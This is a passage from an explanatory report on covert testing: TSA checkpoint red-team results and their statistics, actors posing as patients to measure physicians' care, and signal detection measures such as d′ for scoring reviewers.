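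If a test object gets through, the cause may be a machine that can't detect it, a procedure that leaves a gap, or a screener who wasn't paying attention. *FAA's Preboard Passenger Screening Process* (Mead, 1987) describes a test that congressional auditors from GAO watched. An X-ray operator flagged a bag containing a mock pipe bomb, which a test of the operator alone would have counted as a hit. But the screener who then searched the bag didn't recognize the bomb, put it back and sent the tester on to the gate.

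A checkpoint can miss more weapons than any one of its steps does. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested checkpoints in late 1986, screeners detected about 79% of the weapons in X-ray tests and 81% in tests of the hand search. If a checkpoint stops a weapon in a bag only when both steps work, and the steps are independent, it would stop about 64% of such weapons (0.79 × 0.81).

### The US record

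Few results of these tests are public, and the later ones come from leaks:

| Tests | Share missed | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1978, about 700 X-ray tests | 13% | FAA data, in testimony to Congress |
| 1981 and 1982, X-ray and metal detector tests | 11% and 17% | FAA data, in testimony to Congress |
| Late 1986, 2,419 tests | About 20% | FAA data, which GAO analyzed but didn't validate |
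| 2015, 70 tests | 96% | Leak, later confirmed by unnamed officials |
| 2017, number of tests secret | Around 80% | One unnamed source |

The early tests were easy, so the rise from 13% to 96% doesn't show that screeners became seven times worse. Mead explains that FAA inspectors could put only two or three other things in the bag with the weapon, such as a sweater, a book and a shirt. Screeners in some places also knew the inspectors well. Detection rates at major airports ranged from 34% to 99%, and the FAA acknowledged that some of the high rates might be due to screeners recognizing the inspector.

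In 1997, the FAA began treating its test results as sensitive information, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). The TSA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), have kept later results secret too.

ABC News made the 2015 figure public when Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95% of trials. Officials then confirmed to CNN that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. In one test, a tester set off a metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back, according to Lorenzetti (2015) in *U.S. airport security is worse than you thought*.

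*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that checkpoints failed undercover tests more than half the time in 2017. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." DHS confirmed only that its inspectors had found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and had made eight recommendations.

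### What 67 failures in 70 tests can show

If the tests were independent draws from the same population, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 88% to 99%. Tests at the same airport aren't independent, since they share staff and machines, but this probably matters little here.

Inspector General John Roth, whose office ran the tests, testified in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that the results were consistent across all eight airports. News reports had said the tests took place at "dozens" of airports. If the leaked count covers those eight, screeners at five or more of them missed every test object, because only three objects were caught across all eight.

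The choice of objects and hiding places is a much greater limitation. According to the unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), the auditors aimed to assess body scanners, the software that marks suspicious areas on an outline of the body, and how well screeners followed up. The result therefore applies mainly to objects hidden on a person and is weak evidence of how often screeners miss a pistol forgotten in a backpack.

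Officials have disagreed about how much special knowledge such testers have. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that "red teams", testers who play attackers, know the agency's protocols exactly and can hide things in ways that even the best terrorists couldn't. Homeland Security Today quotes him calling them "super terrorists". But Roth testified that the 2015 testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, and that it would be misleading to suggest the tests didn't reflect the effectiveness of the whole system.

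Roth's point makes the result more worrying, since an attacker would need no great skill to repeat it. But even an untrained tester can choose a hiding place that is likely to work. Suppose screeners miss 95% of weapons hidden in such places and 20% of weapons in bags. If a tenth of the weapons reaching checkpoints are in such places and the rest are in bags, the overall miss rate is 27.5%. If nine-tenths are, it is 87.5%. An average over the usual mix makes sense for passengers who forget they are carrying a gun. A terrorist who knows about the weakness will exploit it every time, so the 95% rate is the better guide in that case.

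The TSA's new head, Peter Neffenger, argued that retraining alone wouldn't solve the problem, because officers had repeatedly shown in annual proficiency evaluations that they had the knowledge and skill to screen well (Government Executive, 2015). These evaluations are presumably announced, though, so they may overstate how well officers do routine work.

Kerley and Cook's source called the 2017 result an improvement. If there were again 70 tests, a fall in the miss rate from 96% to 80% would be larger than chance usually produces. But the rate could also have fallen because the test items were hidden in places that were easier to find, and nobody outside the government can check whether the two sets of tests were alike.

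### Searching for weaknesses and estimating a rate

An agency that is searching for weaknesses should try the methods most likely to succeed. If three testers carry the same fake bomb through the same type of scanner, the agency has good reason to fix the scanner, and 50 more successes would add little. To estimate a miss rate, it needs tests that represent some defined set of threats, including those that screeners usually catch. A suitable plan would have these steps:

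1. Define what the rate should describe: which airports, lanes, hours, objects and hiding places.
2. Choose airports and test times at random, and decide how many tests to run.
3. Weight the types of threat by how often they are likely to occur, or report a separate rate for each type.
4. Have one team build the objects and hide them in the same way every time.
5. Write down beforehand which results to exclude, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones later.
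6. Test several checkpoints at once and leave before word spreads.
7. Report a confidence interval with each rate.

GAO reported in 2019 that the TSA's Inspection office had changed how it ran covert tests since 2016. It hired statisticians, picked airports at random within chosen size categories, and told the local security director about a test only just before it began. It excluded results from officers who had already faced the same test object. For one scenario, its testers tried 280 times to get assembled explosive devices through larger airports in carry-on bags.

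With 280 independent tests, the 95% margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points. But if the office ran ten tests at each of 28 airports, and results within an airport had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, times as large, and the margin would be about 8 points. Spreading the same number of tests over more airports would reduce the margin.

A rate from these 280 tests would describe larger airports, but only for that kind of bomb in carry-on luggage. Inspection bases its scenarios on current intelligence, requires that each would kill people if real, and generally avoids weaknesses it already understands well. This is a sensible way to look for new problems, but an average over such scenarios would be a poor overall miss rate, partly because it would leave out the known weaknesses.

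Another TSA office, Security Operations, ran many more tests to see whether officers followed standard procedures. GAO found that the office chose scenarios mainly by professional judgment and didn't consult the agency's formal risk assessments. The 2016 assessment included 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for passengers the TSA considers low-risk, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for fiscal year 2017 used those lanes.

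### Tests run by local staff

Airport staff carried out most of the Security Operations tests. In 2015, a contractor repeated the local tests at 40 airports, and the officers did worse than they had in the local tests. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* quotes GAO's 2016 account, in which TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Local managers had trouble finding testers the officers wouldn't recognize. Some relied on new hires, the National Guard or employees of other government agencies.

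The TSA responded by sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In all three half-year periods, officers at checkpoints detected more objects in the local tests than in the headquarters ones, and the gap exceeded the limit that the TSA had set for itself. (Both the limit and the rates are secret.)

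Officers passed every local test that GAO observed but failed many of the headquarters tests. GAO's visits suggested some reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognized a test because the staff always used the same bag. The roughly 80 local teams also built their own test objects, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some objects may have been easier to detect than others.

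For checked baggage, the local and headquarters rates were close enough to meet the TSA's standard. This fits the explanation that officers were recognizing testers, since people who screen checked bags usually don't see the passenger. If homemade test objects were the main problem, a gap would probably have appeared for checked baggage too.

Every quarter, the TSA reported the local rates to the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that oversees agency spending, so officials there were judging checkpoints by figures that the TSA's own comparison had shown were unreliable. In October 2018, the TSA told the budget office that it was reviewing the data and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

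### From a failed test to a repair

A covert test can show that an object got through without showing why. Security Operations asked its testers to attribute each failure to an officer's lack of knowledge, lack of skill, or failure to treat a step as important. The headquarters testers whom GAO interviewed said they chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the other two. A manager who planned training from these records could easily train officers in the wrong thing.

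In early 2016, the TSA's Security Operations analyzed covert tests of bag screening and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of objects. It tried new procedures, including having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved in the trial, and the TSA adopted the procedures nationwide.

The TSA was slow to act on other findings. Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide repair process that began in 2015, three of them directly related to checkpoint or baggage screening. By September 2018, the TSA had closed only one of the nine, after two years. For three of the nine, the agency took four to seven months to put an office in charge. GAO blamed the delays on a lack of deadlines, while TSA officials cited changes of leadership and the complexity of some threats.

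Roth told Congress that the TSA's internal tests had already produced results similar to the 2015 failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

### The 2025 report

On July 8, 2025, DHS Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule that most passengers had to take off their shoes. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari's office was covertly testing checkpoints at the time, and on August 26 he sent Noem an urgent letter about the findings. His investigators had concluded that scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The problem was clear without a precise miss rate, and because retraining officers wouldn't fix it, either the scanners or the rule had to change.

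In September, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that they were seven DHS employees, three members of Congress, two people in the inspector general's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. None of them was in the TSA's leadership. Cuffari issued the final report in November and wrote to the department in December, February and March. On March 4, 2026, he told the TSA that he had received no evidence of corrective action, although Noem had testified that all his recommendations were in place.

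DHS and the TSA dispute Cuffari's account. They say they have taken all the recommended steps and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests as evidence that the new shoe policy is safe, according to International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Without the results, or at least the number of tests that involved shoes, that total is not evidence about the weakness he reported.

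On April 3, Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, demanded that the TSA restore the old rule. In a letter published in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, she wrote that the agency still hadn't submitted the formal response due on January 30. She added that the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, had testified that she read the final report in November and agreed with it. McNeill may have read a version without the restricted finding. Cuffari wrote that the restriction had kept his office from discussing the audit properly with the TSA since September.

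Agencies have good reasons to hide such results from the public, since an attacker could copy a successful test from its description. Roth, otherwise very critical of the TSA, thought it was right to classify his results. But the people who run the checkpoints need the details to fix anything. An agency should therefore decide before testing begins who will receive the findings, make sure they have the necessary clearance, and set a date for their reply. Legislators who can't see the details could still receive the number of tests, the types of threat and the dates of any repairs.

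*An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, November 2026) still cited the nine weaknesses from GAO's 2019 report. Jeffrey Price, an aviation professor interviewed for the article, warned against judging today's checkpoints by such old findings and called for more recent testing. Cuffari's investigators had tested checkpoints the year before, but their results were classified.

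## Actors posing as patients: covert tests of physicians

In a covert test of a physician, the planted item is an actor posing as a patient. The actor learns a script for one illness, makes an appointment and sees the physician as any patient would. Researchers call this actor an unannounced standardized patient.

When an actor plays the patient, the tester knows the right diagnosis in advance, whereas often nobody knows for certain what is wrong with a real patient. If a physician mistakes tuberculosis for bronchitis and treats the patient for bronchitis, the medical record will look consistent. *Simulated patients and their reality* describes how this problem hampered early studies of care in India, where researchers could see what care patients received but couldn't compare it with what they needed. Using actors also means every physician sees the same case, so nobody gets a better score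 by having healthier patients.

### From script to score

The tester writes a case with one correct diagnosis and lists what a competent physician should ask, examine and prescribe, usually following national guidelines. The actor's script gives the opening complaint, answers to likely questions and a life story typical of the clinic's patients. The actor mentions some symptoms only if the physician asks about them.

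Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, trained 45 professional actors, about six for each of eight cases, in five sessions. The actors had to remember what the physician did while playing the patient, then fill in a checklist of 35 to 45 items right after the visit. To test the checklists' accuracy, the researchers hid recorders on the actors and obtained 40 usable recordings. The checklists and transcripts agreed on 91% of items. In most of the disagreements, the actor had credited the physician with something that wasn't in the transcript, perhaps because the actors were told to give physicians the benefit of the doubt. The effect on scores was small, as a physician who did 60% of the items would score about 62%.

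A recorder doesn't pick up the silent parts of a physical examination, so Luck and Peabody left 287 examination items out of the comparison. They also recorded each actor only once, so they couldn't check whether an actor played the part the same way every time.

Somebody at the clinic usually has to know about the test. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), a staff member at each practice helped schedule the visits and made sure that clinicians would see the actors, who had no insurance. The same person sent the researchers the clinician's notes, then removed the visit from the practice's billing and quality statistics. After each visit, the researchers emailed the clinician to say that one of their patients had been an actor and to ask whether they had thought the patient was real.

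### Clues about patients' lives

In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver used actors to test whether physicians notice when a patient's circumstances should change the treatment. They wrote four cases, each in several versions. In one case, the patient's asthma was getting worse. One possible complication was medical (acid reflux), and another was that the patient couldn't afford the inhaler. The actors dropped hints that the physicians had to follow up.

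Physicians made an error-free plan in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, 22% of those where the patient's circumstances mattered, and 9% of those that also had a medical complication. Ignorance of the basic illness can't explain most of this drop, since the physicians usually handled the uncomplicated versions well.

In *Uncharted territory*, Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues (2012) estimated the cost of the errors at the rates paid by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Across 399 visits to 111 physicians, the missed and unnecessary services came to about $174,000, or $436 per visit. In the 2020 study, the median excess cost was $231 for visits in which the physician overlooked clues about the patient's circumstances. Schwartz and Weiner disclosed that they owned a company offering this kind of testing, but had not yet earned anything from it.

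A scripted clue is a fair test only if missing such clues harms real patients. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), real patients carried hidden recorders during visits to 139 trainee physicians at two clinics for US veterans. The researchers looked for warning signs, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, and for explanations in the patient's life. The problem improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) when the physician adapted the plan to those circumstances, compared with 28 of 61 (46%) when the physician didn't. This supports counting an overlooked clue as an error. But the study wasn't randomized, and physicians may have adapted their plans more often when the problem was easy to fix.

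These recordings also can't give a full miss rate. The physicians asked about only 177 of the 548 warning signs. If a physician didn't ask and the patient didn't volunteer anything, nobody could tell whether there was anything to find. The physicians took account of 59% of the circumstances that came up, but that figure leaves out any that didn't. With an actor, the tester knows that the patient can't afford the inhaler even if the physician never asks.

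### Checking medical records

Actors can also show how far to trust medical records, which hospitals and insurers often use to judge care. *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?* (Luck, Peabody and colleagues, 2000) compared actors' reports with medical records for 160 visits to 20 physicians. The physicians did 68% of what they should have done according to the actors, but only 54% according to the records.

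The records included only 70% of the necessary steps that the actors reported, but also 19% of those that the actors said hadn't happened. These rates give 0.70 × 68% + 0.19 × 32%, or about 54%, which matches the records' score. By this arithmetic, roughly one recorded step in nine never took place.

Records of physical examinations may be worse. Schwartz and colleagues' 2020 study cites earlier work with actors in which nearly a third of the recorded examination steps hadn't occurred. That figure depends on the actors noticing every step, though. A physician can glance at a patient's neck veins without the patient realizing it, and a hidden audio recorder wouldn't capture the glance.

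Reviewers can miss a physician's error even when the medical record is accurate. Of the $174,000 in costs from errors reported in *Uncharted territory*, someone who read the records without knowing the correct diagnoses could detect only $8,745, or 5%. For example, a note prescribing a stronger asthma drug looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that the patient couldn't afford the old one.

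### What clinicians know and what they do

A physician may miss a diagnosis because they lack the knowledge or because they don't apply it. To distinguish these causes, researchers also give the same physicians an announced test. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) sent four actors to general practitioners during normal working hours, and later asked the same doctors to do their best in a controlled test. Researchers now call the difference between the two results the know-do gap.

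Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, measured it in village clinics and township health centers in rural Sichuan, China. In the announced test, a researcher openly played a patient with diabetes or angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). About a month later, actors came to the clinics unannounced with the same scripts. For each disease, the researchers compared 94 announced tests with 94 actors' visits:

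| | Announced test | Actor's visit |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes: essential questions and examinations | 42% | 27% |
| Diabetes: diagnosed as diabetes | 95% | 80% |
| Diabetes: diagnosed as type 2 | 30% | 4% |
| Diabetes: correct treatment | 34% | 34% |
| Angina: essential questions and examinations | 40% | 33% |
| Angina: correct diagnosis | 17% | 20% |
| Angina: correct treatment | 73% | 60% |

In about 16 of the actors' 94 diabetes visits (17%), the clinician gave a harmful drug, compared with 2 of the 94 announced tests. Meng and colleagues put the share for the actors' visits at nearly 40%, but they count only visits in which the clinician gave any medication.

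The researchers conclude that poor practice holds back care more than poor knowledge does. Their diabetes results partly support this, especially because the clinicians had rehearsed the same case a month earlier. But part of the gap between test answers and practice may only reflect how people answer tests, since a clinician might specify "type 2" for an examiner but simply tell a villager that they have diabetes. The conclusion is hard to accept for angina, because more than 80% of the clinicians who took the announced test failed to diagnose it, so many of them evidently didn't know enough.

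The gap between what clinicians do in covert visits and in announced tests is clearer for tuberculosis. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) combined studies from China, India, Kenya and South Africa. In 1,861 visits, the actor described a cough that had lasted two or three weeks. The share of clinicians who ordered a suitable test ranged from 4% at clinics run by unqualified practitioners in the Indian city of Patna to 90% at Chinese county hospitals, though the 90% figure comes from only 21 visits. When researchers later described the same patient to the same clinicians in an announced test, the share who chose a chest X-ray or sputum test was 47 percentage points higher in China and 62 points higher in Delhi.

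Requiring a tuberculosis test at a first visit may seem unfair, particularly in a polluted city where many people cough. Daniels and colleagues reply that the clinicians weren't simply waiting to see whether the cough went away. They gave medication in 83% of visits, in many cases antibiotics or steroids that can hide the disease and delay diagnosis. The researchers add that better-qualified clinicians ordered more tests, so the scores are useful for ranking clinics even if the standard is too strict. This argument is reasonable, but too strict a standard would still inflate the miss rate.

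### Money and effort

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes several experiments on why clinicians do less than they know how to do. In one experiment in China, actors pretended to have a viral sore throat, which antibiotics don't cure. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 85% of visits when they could profit from the sale, but in 14% when the actor said they would buy any medicine elsewhere. Because testers know the actors don't need antibiotics, they can measure overtreatment, the medical equivalent of a false alarm, as well as missed diagnoses.

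In rural India, Jishnu Das and colleagues sent actors to doctors who worked in both a public clinic and a private practice. The doctors managed the same case correctly more often in their private practices. A difference in knowledge can't explain this, and Kwan and colleagues attribute it to effort.

Profit doesn't explain everything, though. Some actors in India brought a positive tuberculosis test and said they couldn't interpret it. A doctor who only wanted repeat visits could have ignored the result, but doctors managed these patients correctly more often than those who brought no result, even though doing so sometimes cost them money. Many had apparently failed to recognize the disease without the test.

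Another experiment randomly assigned practitioners without formal medical qualifications to a training program. The trainers didn't know which illnesses the actors would present, so they couldn't tailor the training to those cases. Training improved how practitioners managed the cases but didn't reduce unnecessary medication.

### What actors can't test

Actors can describe chest pain, but they can't fake a broken leg or an advanced pregnancy. They also have to avoid invasive tests. The method therefore works best for illnesses that a physician can suspect from a conversation. *Exploratory study*, an evaluation of software that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, tested both the software and emergency physicians on simulated patients. The test wasn't covert, and the physicians could ask questions but not examine anyone. This gave them the same information as the software but left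 out part of their normal work.

Covert tests have mostly been limited to first visits, because by a second appointment each physician would have prescribed something different and the actors could no longer all present the same case. Testing only the first visit can penalize a physician who sensibly leaves some questions for later. To limit this problem, Luck and Peabody chose cases that needed immediate action.

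Most studies send only a few actors to each clinician. The physicians in *Uncharted territory* saw between three and four on average. A physician who handles 73% of such cases correctly has about a 72% chance of making at least one error in four visits, so a single failure is weak evidence of that physician's overall accuracy. A checklist has many more items, but items from the same visit aren't independent.

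Group averages are more dependable, although they describe clinicians rather than patients. Suppose a village has two doctors, one who always treats a disease correctly and one who never does. Their average miss rate is 50%, but if 80% of patients go to the better doctor, only 20% get the wrong treatment. In Patna, Kwan and colleagues found that clinics with more people waiting did tend to manage tuberculosis better.

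### Recognition and consent

Physicians said they had detected the actor in 27 of Luck and Peabody's 40 recorded visits. In Schwartz and colleagues' 2020 study, clinicians answered the email for only 92 of 217 visits, and reported suspicion in 19 of those 92. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten students posed as patients of online doctors in China in 2022. The researchers put the detection rate at zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, but a doctor can be suspicious without saying so.

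Clinicians who recognize an actor could take extra care and score higher, as a laboratory can with a sample it knows is a test. Schwartz and colleagues found no link between suspicion and performance, but with only 19 suspected visits they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their email also revealed the test before asking whether clinicians had suspected it, so some may have falsely remembered a suspicion. It would be better for clinicians to report suspected actors as they go along, as analysts at the Houston laboratory do with mock cases.

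Clinicians often agree in advance to see actors, without knowing when. The clinicians in Sichuan consented to a visit sometime in the next six months, and Luck and Peabody got consent from 144 of 163 eligible physicians. If those who refuse tend to give worse care, the results will overstate the quality of care.

The actors need protection too. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, students posing as patients traveled in pairs and were told to refuse everything except a temperature check and a look at the throat. To protect the clinics, the researchers destroyed the list linking addresses to results.

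### Giving clinicians their results

The 2020 study also tested whether feedback improves care. Actors made 217 visits to 59 clinicians at 22 practices in New Jersey. Most clinicians saw two actors, received a report and a coaching call, and then saw two more. The actors played four different cases in random order, so clinicians couldn't improve just by recognizing a patient they had already seen.

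The share of recommended steps that clinicians carried out rose from 46% to 56%. The largest gain was in advice on quitting smoking, where the share following guidelines rose from 24% to 58%. Clinicians also identified depression more often (70%, up from 52%). But they got no better at finding out why patients weren't taking their diabetes medication, or at identifying patients who were reluctant to have cancer screening. False entries in the records fell slightly, from 18% to 16%.

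The study had no comparison group of clinicians who saw actors but got no feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from clinicians knowing that more actors were on the way. The researchers also compared insurance claims for real patients with those at similar practices. Costs rose less than at the other practices for diabetes and depression, and more for smoking, back pain and cancer screening. Schwartz and colleagues see this as a sign that clinicians had changed how they treated real patients. However, the claims changed for diabetes and cancer screening even though the clinicians had done no better on either with the actors, so something else may have caused the changes.

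Two further visits with feedback and coaching cost about $700 per clinician, not counting overhead. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs program, begun in 2013, that gives physicians regular feedback based on recordings of their real patients instead of actors. The department can follow the same clinics for years this way, but it can't count problems that neither physician nor patient mentions.

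## Scoring reviewers: sensitivity, response bias and rarity

A screener who rejected nearly every bag would have an excellent hit rate but would be very inefficient, as Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) point out. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* (2004) that regulators nevertheless sometimes prefer to judge screeners by their hit rate on threat image projection (TIP). They say that on the day after the September 11 attacks, many screeners rejected bags at the slightest doubt. Hits and false alarms both went up, while the screeners' ability to recognize a threat stayed about the same.

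### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and their readiness to flag items. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies among both faulty and sound items, so the two distributions overlap. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faulty items but also produces more false alarms.

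In the simplest version, both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Sound items have a mean of 0, faulty items have a mean of d′, and the threshold is at *k*. *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28.

The false alarm rate is the share of sound items above *k*, which makes *k* equal to −z(F). The hit rate is the share of faulty items above *k*, so z(H) = d′ − k. Combining the two gives the measure of sensitivity:

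d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold, k − d′/2, which works out to:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive *c* means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag items, and a negative one that the reviewer flags them readily. Here are two reviewers:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 20% | 1.28 | −0.84 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
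| Reviewer B | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | +0.22 |

By this measure, A and B are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, and B could match A's results just by flagging more items. Whether B should depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them faulty, A would catch 10 more faulty items than B and raise 990 more false alarms.

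Suppose a third reviewer, C, has a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. C ranks behind A by hit rate, but C's d′ is 2.68. If C flagged sound items as often as A does, C would catch about 97% of the faulty ones.

### Perfect scores

A reviewer who catches every planted item has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common remedy replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where *N* is the number of items used to calculate the rate. Another, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to every reviewer's hit count and 1 to the number of planted items, then adjusts the counts of false alarms and clean items in the same way.

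With either correction, the d′ of a reviewer who catches every planted item depends on how many items were planted. Under the 1/(2N) rule, a reviewer with 10% false alarms who catches 20 out of 20 gets a d′ of 3.24, and one who catches 200 out of 200 gets 4.09. Catching 200 out of 200 is better evidence of skill, but the two reviewers may be equally good. High scores are therefore comparable only between reviewers whose tests had similar numbers of planted items.

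### When faulty items vary more than sound ones

The simple model also assumes that faulty items vary as much as sound ones. That is doubtful for airport threats, which range from a pistol in plain view to a bomb that looks like ordinary electronics. If *s* is the standard deviation for sound items divided by that for faulty items, then moving the threshold changes z(H) by *s* times the change in z(F). Plotted against each other, the two values form a straight line with slope *s*. A measure called d_a allows for this:

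d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

When *s* is 1, this equals d′. When *s* is 0.5, reviewer A scores 2.15 and reviewer B scores 1.88, so their tie depends on the assumption of equal spread.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested which assumption fits airport screeners better. They asked 31 screeners to inspect some images as they would at work, and to pass others only if they could recognize every object as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so the researchers excluded them. For the other 21, the hit rate on familiar types of threat rose from 79% to 90% with the stricter instruction, and the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%.

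A good measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same. With *s* set to 0.6, d_a barely changed (2.03 and 2.08), but d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. That fall would mean the screeners had become worse at recognizing threats while taking longer over each image.

In a second experiment, 124 screeners also rated their confidence in each decision on a five-point scale. The researchers could then calculate hit and false alarm rates as if each screener had used several thresholds, from strict to loose. The average slope was 0.54 and the median 0.50.

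Sterchi and colleagues recommend comparing hit and false alarm rates first. If one reviewer has a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate than another, that reviewer did better, and no model is needed. If both rates are higher for one reviewer, they advise calculating sensitivity twice, with slopes of 1 and 0.5. Reviewers A and B tie with a slope of 1, and A scores higher with a slope of 0.5, so A is probably at least as good.

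Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier suggested reporting A′ alongside d′. A′ estimates sensitivity from one pair of rates without assuming normal distributions. In their tests with homemade bombs, the plotted points didn't form a straight line, which is a problem for both d_a and d′. But A′ also assumes something about how hits and false alarms rise together, and in Sterchi and colleagues' first experiment it fell as d′ did. The slope of 0.5 comes from X-ray images and isn't a general rule, so anyone testing proofreaders or programmers would need to collect confidence ratings from them.

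### Getting a false alarm rate from live work

All of these measures need a false alarm rate, which live TIP systems usually can't provide because they don't record which alarms on unplanted bags were correct. The alarm rate on those bags still gives a rough upper limit. If a screener catches 80% of the projected threats and stops 10% of the other bags, the false alarm rate can't be much above 10%, so d′ is at least about 2.1. If half of those alarms were correct, for instance because the bags contained too much liquid, d′ would be about 2.5. Checking a random sample of alarms would show which figure is closer.

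The tester can also plant items that look suspicious but are fine, such as an umbrella whose handle resembles a gun barrel. In a manual, these could be a rare but correct spelling or a surprising but accurate figure. If reviewers mark what they object to, the tester knows at once that an alarm about one of these items is false.

Planted sound items also make it harder to cheat. When every projected image is a threat, a screener who notices that an image is badly merged knows the answer. If some of the badly merged images show umbrellas, the flaw no longer reveals the answer. However, the false alarm rate will be higher on umbrellas chosen to look like guns than on ordinary luggage, so it is useful for comparing reviewers who saw the same mix but not for predicting how many bags staff will have to search.

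### How rarity affects the miss rate

Reviewers' thresholds also depend on how often they expect to find something. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

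A stricter threshold for rare targets is sensible up to a point. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should set the threshold at

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)]

where *p* is the prevalence. If both mistakes cost the same and half the items are faulty, *c* should be 0. If only 1% are faulty, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 should set *c* at about 2.2, and would then miss 87% of them. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, *c* should be 0 even at 1%. A missed bomb costs far more than that, so a screener who becomes stricter just because bombs are rare is making a mistake.

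Wolfe's group continued the work with simulated baggage in 2007. Sterchi and colleagues report that hits and false alarms both fell when targets were rare, along a line with a slope of about 0.6. This suggests that the threshold moved while sensitivity stayed about the same. Wolfe's group also tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms.

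In 2013, the group found that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets, but this time d′ was lower when targets were rare, so sensitivity may have fallen as well. Unequal spreads are unlikely to explain the drop, because with a slope below 1, a stricter threshold would have raised d′.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of search at a prevalence of 40–60% with search at 30% or less. Rarity made searchers much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations of *c*, and had no reliable effect on d′. However, if faulty items varied more than sound ones in many of these studies, the stricter threshold should have raised d′, so the lack of change could hide a small loss of sensitivity.

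The average shift in threshold may also be larger than the shift in live work. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The shift was also larger when searchers learned after each item whether they had been right, which most reviewers rarely learn at work. In one study of road hazards that Caruso and colleagues describe, rarity increased misses only when people received this feedback.

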